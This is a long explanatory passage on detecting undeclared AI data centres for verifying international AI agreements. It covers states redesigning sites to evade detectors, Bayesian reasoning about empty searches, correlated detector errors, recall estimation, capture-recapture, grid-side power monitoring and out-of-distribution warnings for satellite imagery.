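An inspection could establish which chips a site has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors need permission to enter, which a state might refuse for a military site. If the monitor had tracked the chips from the factory, it would already know their type when they arrived.

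At an undeclared site with an unknown owner, the monitor would have neither record. If the site had 170 megawatts of AI equipment in 2028, estimates of its computing power would range from about 47,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents, based on the lowest and highest ratios projected for individual buildings at Horinger and Omaha. Knowing the country would narrow the range only if the monitor could rule out smuggled chips.

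## Sites redesigned to avoid recognition

A state that runs an undeclared data centre has a reason to change how the data centre looks from above. Such a change is a strategic shift, a domain shift in which the target changes because someone is looking for it. Most of the shifts described so far are natural shifts, which would have happened even if nobody had been searching, because snow falls, architects follow local habits and chips improve. Both kinds can produce the same image, since they differ in the owner's reasons.

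### A target that reacts to the detector

Under a natural shift, the monitor may not know the target distribution p_T, but its choice of detector doesn't affect it. Under a strategic shift, it does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models that change what they predict, writes the distribution as a function of the model:

p_T = D(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that the model meets once it is in use. The monitor wants the average loss for θ on D(θ), called the performative risk, to be low. A test on older images measures the loss on a distribution from before anyone had reacted to the model.

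*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) points out that guarantees for ordinary distribution shift usually depend on the distance between the training and test distributions. A monitor can't measure that distance in advance here, because using the detector creates the new distribution. The paper describes the strategic case as one in which each input is changed to get the most favourable classification that cost and feasibility allow.

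Those limits can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a secret site is worth 20 units to a state if nobody finds it. Detector A relies on the site's appearance, and detector B relies on a physical by-product of the site's work. If the state changes the feature a detector relies on, that detector always misses the site.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in tests | 0.90 | 0.70 |
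| Cost of changing the feature | 1 | 50 |
| State's expected gain from changing it | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | 0.70 × 20 = 14 |
| State's best choice | Change it | Leave it |
| Recall in use | 0 | 0.70 |

Detector A scores higher than Detector B on every test but finds none of the redesigned sites. Detector B keeps its advantage only while the site is worth less than about 71 units (50 ÷ 0.70). Above that value, the state would pay to change the by-product as well.

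Retraining may not solve the problem, because the state can change the design again after the monitor has collected examples of the new one and trained on them. According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), repeated retraining converges under certain mathematical conditions, but the resulting model may not have the lowest performative risk. As with secret nuclear sites, the monitor can retrain only on redesigned sites that somebody has found.

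A fall in the number of alarms is also ambiguous, because it can happen whether a state has kept its secret site or closed it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the truth, from improvement, which changes the truth. A state that keeps its site but no longer triggers the alarm has gamed the detector. If it closes the site for fear of discovery, that is improvement, and the detector has worked as a deterrent.

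*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes natural from strategic shift in discussing a different kind of classifier, one that infers what AI chips are doing from measurements such as their power draw. The shift is natural if another country's chips and software differ from those in the training data, and strategic if a capable state tries to deceive the classifier. Earlier studies classified chip workloads successfully, but none involved an adversary. The same caution applies to every recall figure in the experiments on buildings, farms and vehicles described earlier.

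### Publishing a recognition rule

A state reacts to what it believes about the detector. Publishing the rule makes that belief accurate, which can make a useful clue useless. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies to verification in general. If the technical details are public, every party can test them and come to trust them, but the inspected state can also study them for weaknesses. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

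For data centres, much of the detection rule is already public, because Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists have both published lists of features to look for. They had good reason to, since journalists and local residents can use the lists too. Secrecy would also be a drawback in an agreement, because an accused state could not check the rule and other members would have to take the monitor's word for it. The rule would not stay secret forever either, because each inspection request reveals something about what the monitor looks for.

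### Can a determined state defeat any detector?

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Detectors recognise sites by their appearance.
2. An owner can change a site's appearance at some cost.
3. A determined state will pay that cost.
4. Therefore a determined state can defeat the detectors.

The first premise is mostly true of the models in this field, which learn from pixels. But some of the features visible in an image are physically necessary. Computers produce heat, so a site that houses them needs cooling equipment, though its roof can be any colour.

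The second premise is hard to deny, but Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a data centre from satellites would probably involve more people as well as more expense, and each of those people is a possible whistleblower or intelligence source. A detector that a state can defeat may still be worth having, because the effort to defeat it creates other evidence.

The third premise depends on what the state wants. A government that needs a large amount of computing power quickly may not accept a slower and more expensive project, though one that fears falling behind a rival might accept almost any expense.

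Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only detectors that rely on appearance. Concluding that the site would stay secret also requires assuming that the changes leave no other trace a monitor would notice.

### Physical by-products

Large-scale computing requires power, chips and builders, and it produces heat. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* describes features as manipulable, improvable or immutable. An owner can change a manipulable feature without changing the fact being predicted. A site's appearance is largely manipulable. Power use is closer to improvable, because a state that halves the power to a given set of chips also gets less computing from them. A monitor should therefore look for improvable features.

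A data center's outdoor cooling equipment is difficult to alter because it must remove so much heat. Warming a cubic metre of air by 15°C absorbs about 18 kilojoules, so removing 100 megawatts of heat with air alone takes about 5,500 cubic metres every second, more than the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the cooling equipment has to stand outside because blowing air out of the sides of the building wouldn't be enough.

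Construction is also easy to notice. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometres and will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that it will cost $32 billion and take about two years to build. Around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. They came from several organisations, which makes them hard to vet.

The supply chain for AI chips is even narrower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce chips. A state can redesign a building by itself, but replacing these suppliers would be much harder.

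However, the link between by-products and computing power weakens as chips become more efficient. If efficiency rises 43% a year, the rate calculated earlier, computing capacity that needs 119 megawatts today would need only about 41 megawatts in three years. Algorithms are also improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of more than four every year. A state repeating the same work in 2028 may therefore need a much less conspicuous site than it would today.

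### Shared traces and smaller sites

Many industries leave the same traces as data centres. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the other users with a large, continuous load. They also cite official US figures of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts each, which is within the range of large AI data centres, and the biggest reach 500 megawatts.

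Smaller sites also leave less distinctive traces. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers would be unusual on a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Cooling towers are therefore a useful clue, but the country has almost six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3% still means well over 100,000 candidates. A 100-kilowatt site could use the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of all commercial buildings.

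Supply records have gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, about a million AI chips would still have no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since Horinger, one of the largest known sites in China, has only about a tenth as many chips.

These problems do not fully restore the pessimistic argument. Traces shared with smelters and bitcoin mines mainly reduce precision, because a monitor has to check more of those facilities. Small size is more serious because it reduces recall.

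### Whether a large site can stay secret

In November 2025, Epoch AI argued that very large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling systems are too big to miss. It also argued that a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project was enormous too, and its size didn't reveal it to the public. But there were no satellites then, and Soviet spies learned a great deal about it from people inside.

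Epoch AI also says that a building with many giant chillers beside it has a good chance of being a data centre. That is a claim about precision, but secrecy depends on recall, the chance that a data centre has chillers that a monitor can see and recognise. The heat that gigawatt sites must shed is a reason to expect high recall for them. Epoch AI's record of finding sites is weaker evidence. Its database grew from the 13 American sites covered in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) to 86 sites by September 2026, but Epoch AI relies partly on news to find sites, and most of the owners weren't trying to hide them.

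Verification researchers are more cautious. Wasil and colleagues list imagery as one of ten verification methods, which they group by whether they need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, access to it, or rules for the hardware. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images to choose suspect sites for inspection, along with documents from suppliers of specialised components and information from staff. The Federation of American Scientists also wants imagery to be one element among several. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

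The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they have different sites in mind. Epoch AI's argument is about gigawatt campuses, whereas a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, less than a hundredth as much. The dispute is about sites between these sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. If a state does try to hide sites, they say hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that this judgement is very uncertain.

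### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Epoch AI could easily collect useful evidence by recording which source first revealed each site in its database. Its view would be much stronger if imagery alone had revealed many of the sites before any news report or permit. If public announcements came first for nearly all of them, the database would show only that analysts can confirm what they have already heard.

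A better test would be a blind trial in which a cooperating government chooses a region with data centres that no public database lists, including some of unusual design, and lets an independent team search it using only imagery. If the team found 29 out of 29, the calculation used earlier for foreign data centres would give a recall of at least about 90%. The result would apply only to sites of similar size, so the trial would need separate groups of, say, 10, 50 and 200 megawatts. The trial would also measure performance only against the designs it included. Repeating it with designs chosen by people who knew the first round's results would show how quickly recall falls once a state has studied them.

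Whether imagery is enough also depends on the size of site that matters under the agreement. If only gigawatt sites matter, Epoch AI's position is convincing even without a trial, because nobody has suggested a plausible way to hide so much power, heat and labour for years. The case for relying on imagery is already weak for sites of 10 megawatts, and smaller sites come to matter as power requirements fall.

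### Unusual designs with ordinary explanations

Owners often change their designs for reasons of cost, climate or speed, and a monitor that expects redesigns meant to avoid recognition may mistake these changes for them. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, space in shared data centres and the company's traditional buildings. Epoch AI's notes, which 404 Media quotes, link this mix to Meta's turn towards AI. The Federation calls xAI's Colossus site in Memphis unique because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Neither company was hiding its site, and Amazon was not hiding its sites either, though its standard design lacks obvious fans.

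Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, five of them secret. If 20% of the ordinary sites and 80% of the secret ones look unusual, the monitor will find 39 unusual ordinary sites and four unusual secret ones. An unusual site has a 9% chance of being secret, compared with 2.5% for a site chosen at random. That justifies another image or a question to the government, but 39 of the 43 unusual sites would be ordinary. The 80% is also a guess, and if secret sites are no more likely than others to look unusual, an unusual design is not evidence of intent.

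Comparing a site with those of other owners can help show whether a design change was meant to avoid recognition. If companies in several countries, including some with nothing to hide, adopt the same feature at about the same time, the likely explanation is cost or technology. A feature that appears in only one country, soon after a monitor publishes its recognition rule, deserves more attention, although a new building code or a water shortage could also explain it.

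Secrecy itself is weak evidence. AI companies rent computing power through ordinary commercial deals, yet 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that these deals are sometimes secret. Governments also have data centres for classified work unrelated to AI.

An agreement can avoid much of this guesswork if it requires states to declare their sites. The monitor then only has to show that a site was not declared, whatever the reason for its design. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check information about a facility's design, including during construction. They add that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. States would have to accept this rule before anyone accused them.

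## What it means when a search finds nothing

Even if an agreement makes every undeclared site a violation, the monitor still has to look for such sites. If it finds none, either the country has no hidden sites or the detector missed them. How much the monitor should trust an empty search depends on the detector's recall in that country, which is usually the figure the monitor knows least about.

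### How much an empty search should lower suspicion

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the country has a hidden site, and let r be the chance that the search would find it. Suppose that follow-up checks clear every false alarm, so a search of a country with no site always ends empty. By Bayes' rule:

P(site | nothing found) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

If π is 0.20 and r is 0.9, the probability that the target is present despite an empty search is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. If r is only 0.3, the probability is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%, not far below the 20% estimated before the search. A monitor that assumes the 0.9 recall measured in its home country, when recall abroad is actually 0.3, therefore reports a probability about six times too low. An error of that size is plausible given the drops in accuracy described in earlier sections.

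The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds of a hidden site by the miss rate, 1 − r. Governments that start with different odds can therefore agree on the factor by which an empty search should lower them, although their final odds will still differ.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, recall 0.9 | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
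| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 41% |

To bring a suspicion of 20% down to 1% with one search, the monitor would need a recall of about 0.96.

A search is less likely to miss every hidden site when there are several. If a state has five, and the search finds each with a probability of 0.3 independently of the others, the chance of finding none is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Finding nothing is then as informative as finding nothing in a search for a single site with a recall of 0.83. But if all five follow one design that the detector can't recognise, the extra sites don't make a detection more likely.

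An empty search should also change what the monitor looks for next. Suppose the 20% is made up of a 10% chance of a site with an open substation and a 10% chance of one with an enclosed substation, and that recall is 0.95 for open substations and 0.40 for enclosed ones, as in the earlier example. After an empty search, the total falls to 7.5%, and enclosed substations account for more than nine-tenths of it. Looking specifically for enclosed substations would then be more useful than running the same detector again.

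### The search for Air France Flight 447

Search planners use the same calculation for lost ships and aircraft. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they interpreted the unsuccessful searches of 2009 and 2010. In one, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders.

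Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The team thought the second case more likely and settled on 77%.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The crash had apparently disabled both beacons, and one that investigators later recovered gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second probability map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map, and a sonar search found it in April 2011 after about a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014)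 points out that planners who had treated the area as cleared would never have found it.

The team knew from past searches that detection rates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic, so it used no sensor detection rate above 0.9. It also assumed a 70% chance that the first search for floating debris had been ineffective for most of its six days, for unknown reasons.

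A monitor could account for a possible blind spot when interpreting an empty search. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hidden site has a design the detector never recognises, and that recall on other designs is 0.9. The chance of missing a hidden site is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If the monitor initially thought there was a 20% chance that a site existed, an empty search would lower that to 8.5%, compared with 2.4% if the blind spot were ignored. Even perfect recall on the other designs would only lower it to 7.0%.

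### Detectors that miss the same sites

Running a second detector helps less when both detectors miss the same sites. If each misses 30% of sites, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss exactly the same sites. Detectors trained on the same labelled sites are likely to fall somewhere in between, because neither has seen the designs missing from the training data.

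In the table, every detector has a miss rate of 30%. The detectors all share a blind spot that contains some of the sites, and their misses on the remaining sites are independent.

| Share of sites in the blind spot | Missed by both of two detectors | Missed by all of ten detectors | A 20% suspicion after two empty searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | Less than 0.001% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 14% | 10% | 3.5% |
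| 20% | 21% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 7.0% |

Very different models can make many of the same errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to label land cover in a farmland image with 204 bands of light. In one run, all ten mislabelled the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. Ten models that each missed 40% of the pixels independently would share only about four errors on average. In 83% of the wrong answers on the shared pixels, the models had mistaken one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes were ambiguous in the data, so changing the model didn't help. The experiment used a single image with no buildings, so its figures don't apply to data centres, but it is a good reason not to count a new architecture's result as independent evidence.

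A monitor can measure how much the detectors' misses overlap wherever it has ground truth. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a score equal to one minus the average share of outputs that every detector gets wrong. If two detectors each miss 30 of 100 declared sites, with one site in each image, and 25 of the misses are the same, the score is 0.75, leaving aside false alarms. It would be 0.91 if the misses were independent.

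A different kind of evidence is usually more valuable than another detector. The Air France searchers succeeded with sonar, which didn't depend on the beacons. Similarly, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, because a whistleblower's chance of noticing an undeclared data centre depends little on what its roof looks like.

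### The cost of a lower threshold

The monitor could also lower the detector's threshold. In this invented example, a country has a million candidate buildings, 20 of which are hidden sites.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hidden sites found | 6 | 14 |
| Hidden sites missed | 14 | 6 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 0.14% |

With the lower threshold, the detector finds eight more sites but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 1,125 for each extra site. It still classifies 99% of the ordinary buildings correctly. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) similarly warns that detectors with 99% accuracy on benchmarks make a huge number of errors over large areas.

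If an analyst can clear a false alarm in 15 minutes, each extra site found takes about 280 hours of work, or seven weeks for one person. That seems a reasonable amount of work to find a secret data centre. The alarms that images can't settle are a bigger problem. If 2% of the false alarms needed an inspection, the lower threshold would raise the number of fruitless inspections from 20 to 200, which few states would tolerate.

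Tired analysts may also dismiss real sites along with the false alarms. If they wrongly cleared one in five real sites that the model flagged, recall would fall from 0.7 to 0.56. If they wrongly cleared 57%, recall would return to 0.3, erasing the gain from the lower threshold. A lower threshold also doesn't help with a site that scores no higher than an ordinary warehouse.

### Estimating recall in another country

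All these calculations need the detector's recall in the country that the monitor searched. Most methods of estimating recall tend to overstate it.

The simplest way to estimate a detector's recall is to run it over sites that the state has declared. If it finds 34 out of 40, the estimated recall is 0.85. But declared sites may be easier to find than hidden ones, because they are often large, their owners have no reason to hide them, and the detector may even have been trained on images of them. The state also chooses which sites to declare. A detector that misses half of the declared sites is unlikely to do better on hidden ones, but a detector that finds every declared site may still miss all the hidden ones.

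The whole search process needs testing, not just the model. In *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026) used a detector to audit French records of rooftop solar panels. The model's recall was 0.84, but recall fell to 0.61 after the later processing steps. They measured recall in each of 93 areas, partly with panels from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers map more thoroughly in some places than others. To check whether this affected the results, they compared these panels with ones they had labelled by hand and found no clear difference in recall. They acknowledge that some bias within rural areas could remain.

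Kasmi and colleagues also give a formula for the margin of error. For recall alone, with n test sites and 95% confidence, it becomes:

relative margin ≈ 1.96 × √[(1 − R) / (R × n)]

If recall R is estimated at 0.6 from 30 declared sites, the margin of error means the true value could be between about 0.42 and 0.78. Even if the declared sites were representative, an empty search could lower a suspicion of 20% to anything between 5% and 13%.

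Secret sites revealed by other means, such as a defector, are more like the sites the detector is meant to find. The monitor can run the detector on images from before the revelation to see whether it would have found the site. There will be few such cases, and they can bias the estimate of recall. Projects with many workers and foreign suppliers are more likely to have a defector, but they also tend to be larger and so easier to detect, which makes recall look too high. But if the detector finds a site first, the monitor may never learn that a defector would have revealed it, and leaving out those successes makes recall look too low.

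Reviewers can also check a random sample of the images that the detector didn't flag. Magesh, Rothbacher and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comprehensive Dataset of Factory Farms in California*, after dividing most of the state into 496,093 tiles. Reviewers first examined 4.3% of the imagery, chosen mainly from the detector's flags and official permits. This imagery contained 99.7% of the farm tiles in the final dataset. Reviewers then examined 26,925 of the remaining tiles. From the few farms in this sample, Magesh and colleagues estimated that their list of 2,121 farms was 98% complete, with a 95% interval of 82% to 98%.

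The lower end of the interval is so far from 98% because farms are rare in the unflagged tiles. Among tiles with no detection, the estimated share with a farm was 0.01%, but it could have been as high as 0.13%, which would mean about 500 more tiles with farms across the state. Hidden data centres would be far rarer. If reviewers checked 27,000 of a million unflagged buildings and found no site, there could still be up to about 110 among the rest, at 95% confidence. To rule out five or more, they would have to check about 45% of the buildings. They would also have to recognise a site when they saw one, and Magesh and colleagues note that unobserved farms may look different from observed ones.

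### Capture and recapture

Two independent searches can provide an estimate of recall without a complete list of sites. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains the method with fish. Someone catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the population, which gives a total of 7/0.4, or about 17 fish. For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ sites, with m in common:

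estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

estimated recall of the first search = m / n₂

If the first search finds 30 data centres, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 and the first search has an estimated recall of 0.6. Together the two searches have found 38, so about 12 remain to be found.

The calculation assumes that finding a site in one search doesn't make it more likely that the other will find it. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies the method to two inspectors looking for defects, and makes the same assumption. The assumption fails if the second team starts from the first team's list, or if both searches find conspicuous sites more easily. Suppose a country has 50 conspicuous and 50 inconspicuous sites, and each search finds 80% of the conspicuous sites and 10% of the inconspicuous ones. Each search finds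 45 sites, with an average overlap of 32.5, so the estimated total is 62 instead of 100. The estimated recall is 0.72, but the true recall is 0.45.

Pairing satellite images with a different source, such as equipment sales, would reduce this bias, but the estimate would still miss any site that neither source can reveal. The method also gives no estimate for hidden sites if both searches find none, because then n₁, n₂ and m are all zero. The monitor would have to estimate recall on ordinary data centres and assume that it is similar for hidden ones.

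### Comparing the finds with an independent total

A monitor can compare what it has found with an expected total from another source, if it has one. Kasmi and colleagues corrected their detector's results for its measured precision and recall, and estimated that France had 4.03 gigawatts of small rooftop solar systems. The grid operator's records showed 3.90 gigawatts, a difference of 3.3%.

The national totals matched closely, but local differences were much larger. In Corse-du-Sud, in southern Corsica, the records were missing 61% of the estimated capacity. Nationally, 25 areas had significantly less on record than the estimate and eight had more, so the errors partly cancelled out. A monitor that compared only national totals could likewise overlook a large undeclared site if it had overestimated others.

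Missing records also didn't mean that anyone was hiding solar panels. In the 18 areas where the gap persisted under stricter assumptions, Kasmi and colleagues traced 45% of the missing capacity to places where small local electricity distributors report to the national operator through separate channels. The researchers couldn't explain the rest.

Electricity provides another total that a monitor can check, in much smaller units. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, explains that the power entering part of a grid must equal the total at the meters downstream plus losses. A gap larger than the losses suggests an unmetered load. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20–40 kilowatts, about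 as much as a cluster of 16 H100 chips with its cooling.

This check doesn't depend on a building's appearance, so its errors should be largely independent of an image detector's. But a foreign monitor needs the utility's data, the balance doesn't include power that a site generates for itself, and an unexplained load may come from something other than computing.

### Epoch AI's coverage estimate

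For AI data centres, the best public example of an independent total is the one behind Epoch AI's coverage figure of 46% on 3 December 2026, with its 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The calculation is:

coverage = capacity at the sites in the database ÷ total deployed capacity

The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and the number of Huawei chips by combining outside analysts' estimates. Errors in these figures help explain the wide interval. If the capacity given for the listed sites is correct, unlisted capacity could be between about 0.25 and 2.3 times that amount.

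The total isn't fully independent of the database either. Epoch AI bases its sales figures for Amazon mainly on a company disclosure, but also uses information about Amazon's large data centres. If it overestimated the number of chips at one of these sites, the error could raise both sides of the comparison and not show up in the coverage figure.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 54% is in hidden sites, for several reasons:

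- Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that started operating before 2024, and it gives priority to large ones. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity.
- It takes time to install chips after delivery, so some of the chips that a company has sold may not be running anywhere yet.
- Some sites are simply too obscure for Epoch AI to have heard of, though nobody is trying to conceal them.
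- Epoch AI may have the wrong power or chips for a site it has listed, which changes the coverage without any site being missing.

The figure's history supports this. Coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and has since tripled, more likely because Epoch AI's researchers added sites than because owners stopped hiding them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) made a similar comparison with chip production and sales, and estimated that its dataset of more than 500 systems covered only 10–20% of existing capacity.

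Coverage also differs from a detector's recall because Epoch AI doesn't rely on imagery alone and measures the share of capacity, not the share of sites. If the world had ten sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each and 100 sites with 5,000 each, a database of the ten large sites would cover 67% of the capacity but only 9% of the sites.

Even much higher coverage would not rule out a secret data centre. The 105,000 chips operating at Horinger are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take as the world total. To notice that a site of that size was missing, a monitor would need to know both the total and the capacity of every listed site to within a fraction of one percent. One site would be a larger share of a single country's total, but to work out that total the monitor would need to know how many chips had entered the country, including smuggled ones.

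## Detecting unfamiliar images and adapting models to them

Monitors who can't show that a search was complete can still try to improve the next one. Software can warn them when images differ from the training data, and several methods adapt a detector to a new country with few or no labels from that country. The software is much better at recognising unfamiliar landscapes than unfamiliar buildings. In tests on unseen countries, adaptation has usually recovered only a few percentage points of accuracy.

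### How a warning works

Out-of-distribution detection covers methods that warn when an input is unlike the training data. They measure how unusual an image is, not whether it shows a target. The simplest use the model's own output. A classifier produces a raw number z for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability method flags an image as possibly unfamiliar when the largest of these probabilities is low. It would flag an image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but not one with 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

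Other methods use the features, the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features f lie from the average μ for a class, taking into account how much the training images vary (their covariance, C):

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If warehouses in the training data average 10 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 2, a building that measures 16 has a distance of 3.

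A batch test compares a group of new images with a reference group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group that falls below each value of one feature, then measures the largest gap between the two shares. Larger batches can reveal smaller shifts. With a large reference group, the gap must exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant for a batch of 16 images, but only 0.17 for a batch of 64.

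Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three open-source toolkits for detecting distribution shift. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others assembled by different researchers, using only the categories the collections shared. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the harder collection, a large enough drop to warrant a warning.

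On that shift, six methods that score single images had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. At those rates, a search of a million buildings would flag more than 800,000 of them.

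Batch tests generally did better, and their detection rates rose with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test was consistently reliable even with 16 images, while another batch test needed many more. The slowest single-image method took 3.7 milliseconds per image, or about an hour for a million images, which is fast enough for a monitor but might be too slow for a drone.

But a batch warning applies to the whole batch, so it can't point to any particular building. It can show a monitor that the recall it measured at home may no longer apply, perhaps in one province more than another. The collections also differed in several ways at once, so Almansour and Tonguz couldn't say which difference the tests had detected.

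### Unfamiliar landscapes and familiar-looking buildings

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) presents TARDIS, a warning system that needs no labels from the new region. TARDIS clusters a trained model's internal activations for two sets of images, one from the training data and one of unknown origin. If a cluster contains very few training images, TARDIS provisionally labels the other images in it as unfamiliar. It then uses these labels to train a simple classifier that can score any later image.

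The researchers tested TARDIS in 17 set-ups where they knew the right answer and compared it with a version trained on the true labels. The table gives the AUROC for six of the set-ups.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | True labels | TARDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Floods in Nepal | Floods in the US Midwest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine types of land cover | Seas and lakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
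| Nine types of land cover | Industrial areas | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Nine types of land cover | Residential areas | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Nine types of land cover | Highways | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Without true labels, TARDIS performed nearly as well as the version that had them. For highways, though, both were close to chance. The main cause must be the activations, which barely distinguished highways from the other types. This may be because, with ten-metre pixels, an image of a highway consists largely of the fields and houses beside it.

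In a larger trial, Ekim and colleagues applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 1,200 randomly chosen places around the world. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, and it was fast enough to map mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. A monitor could use such a map to decide where to collect more training images.

A warning about unfamiliar images can help with a secret site that looks strange, but not with a data centre hidden in an ordinary-looking hall, which would be a harder case than the highways. The detector's training data probably include thousands of warehouses, labelled as empty tiles, so a hall that resembles them would score low both as a data centre and for unfamiliarity. If the monitor examined the most unusual 1% of a million buildings, it would have 10,000 images to check, many of them perhaps stadiums, temples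 and refineries, and the hall would be among the other 990,000.

### Calibration and confident errors

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the tiles it labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

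Suppose a model makes 80 predictions at 0.95 confidence and gets 76 right, and makes another 20 at 0.60 confidence and gets eight right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for the larger group and 0.20 for the smaller one, which holds a fifth of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

Many models become more confident the further an image lies from the boundary between two classes, so a high score on an unfamiliar image does not show that the model is right. For example, a detector might have one feature x, which runs from −3 to 3 in the training images, and the score 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A typical site at x = 2 scores 0.88. An unfamiliar object at x = 6 scores 0.998, although the developers have no evidence about images like it. An unfamiliar data centre at x = −6 would score 0.002.

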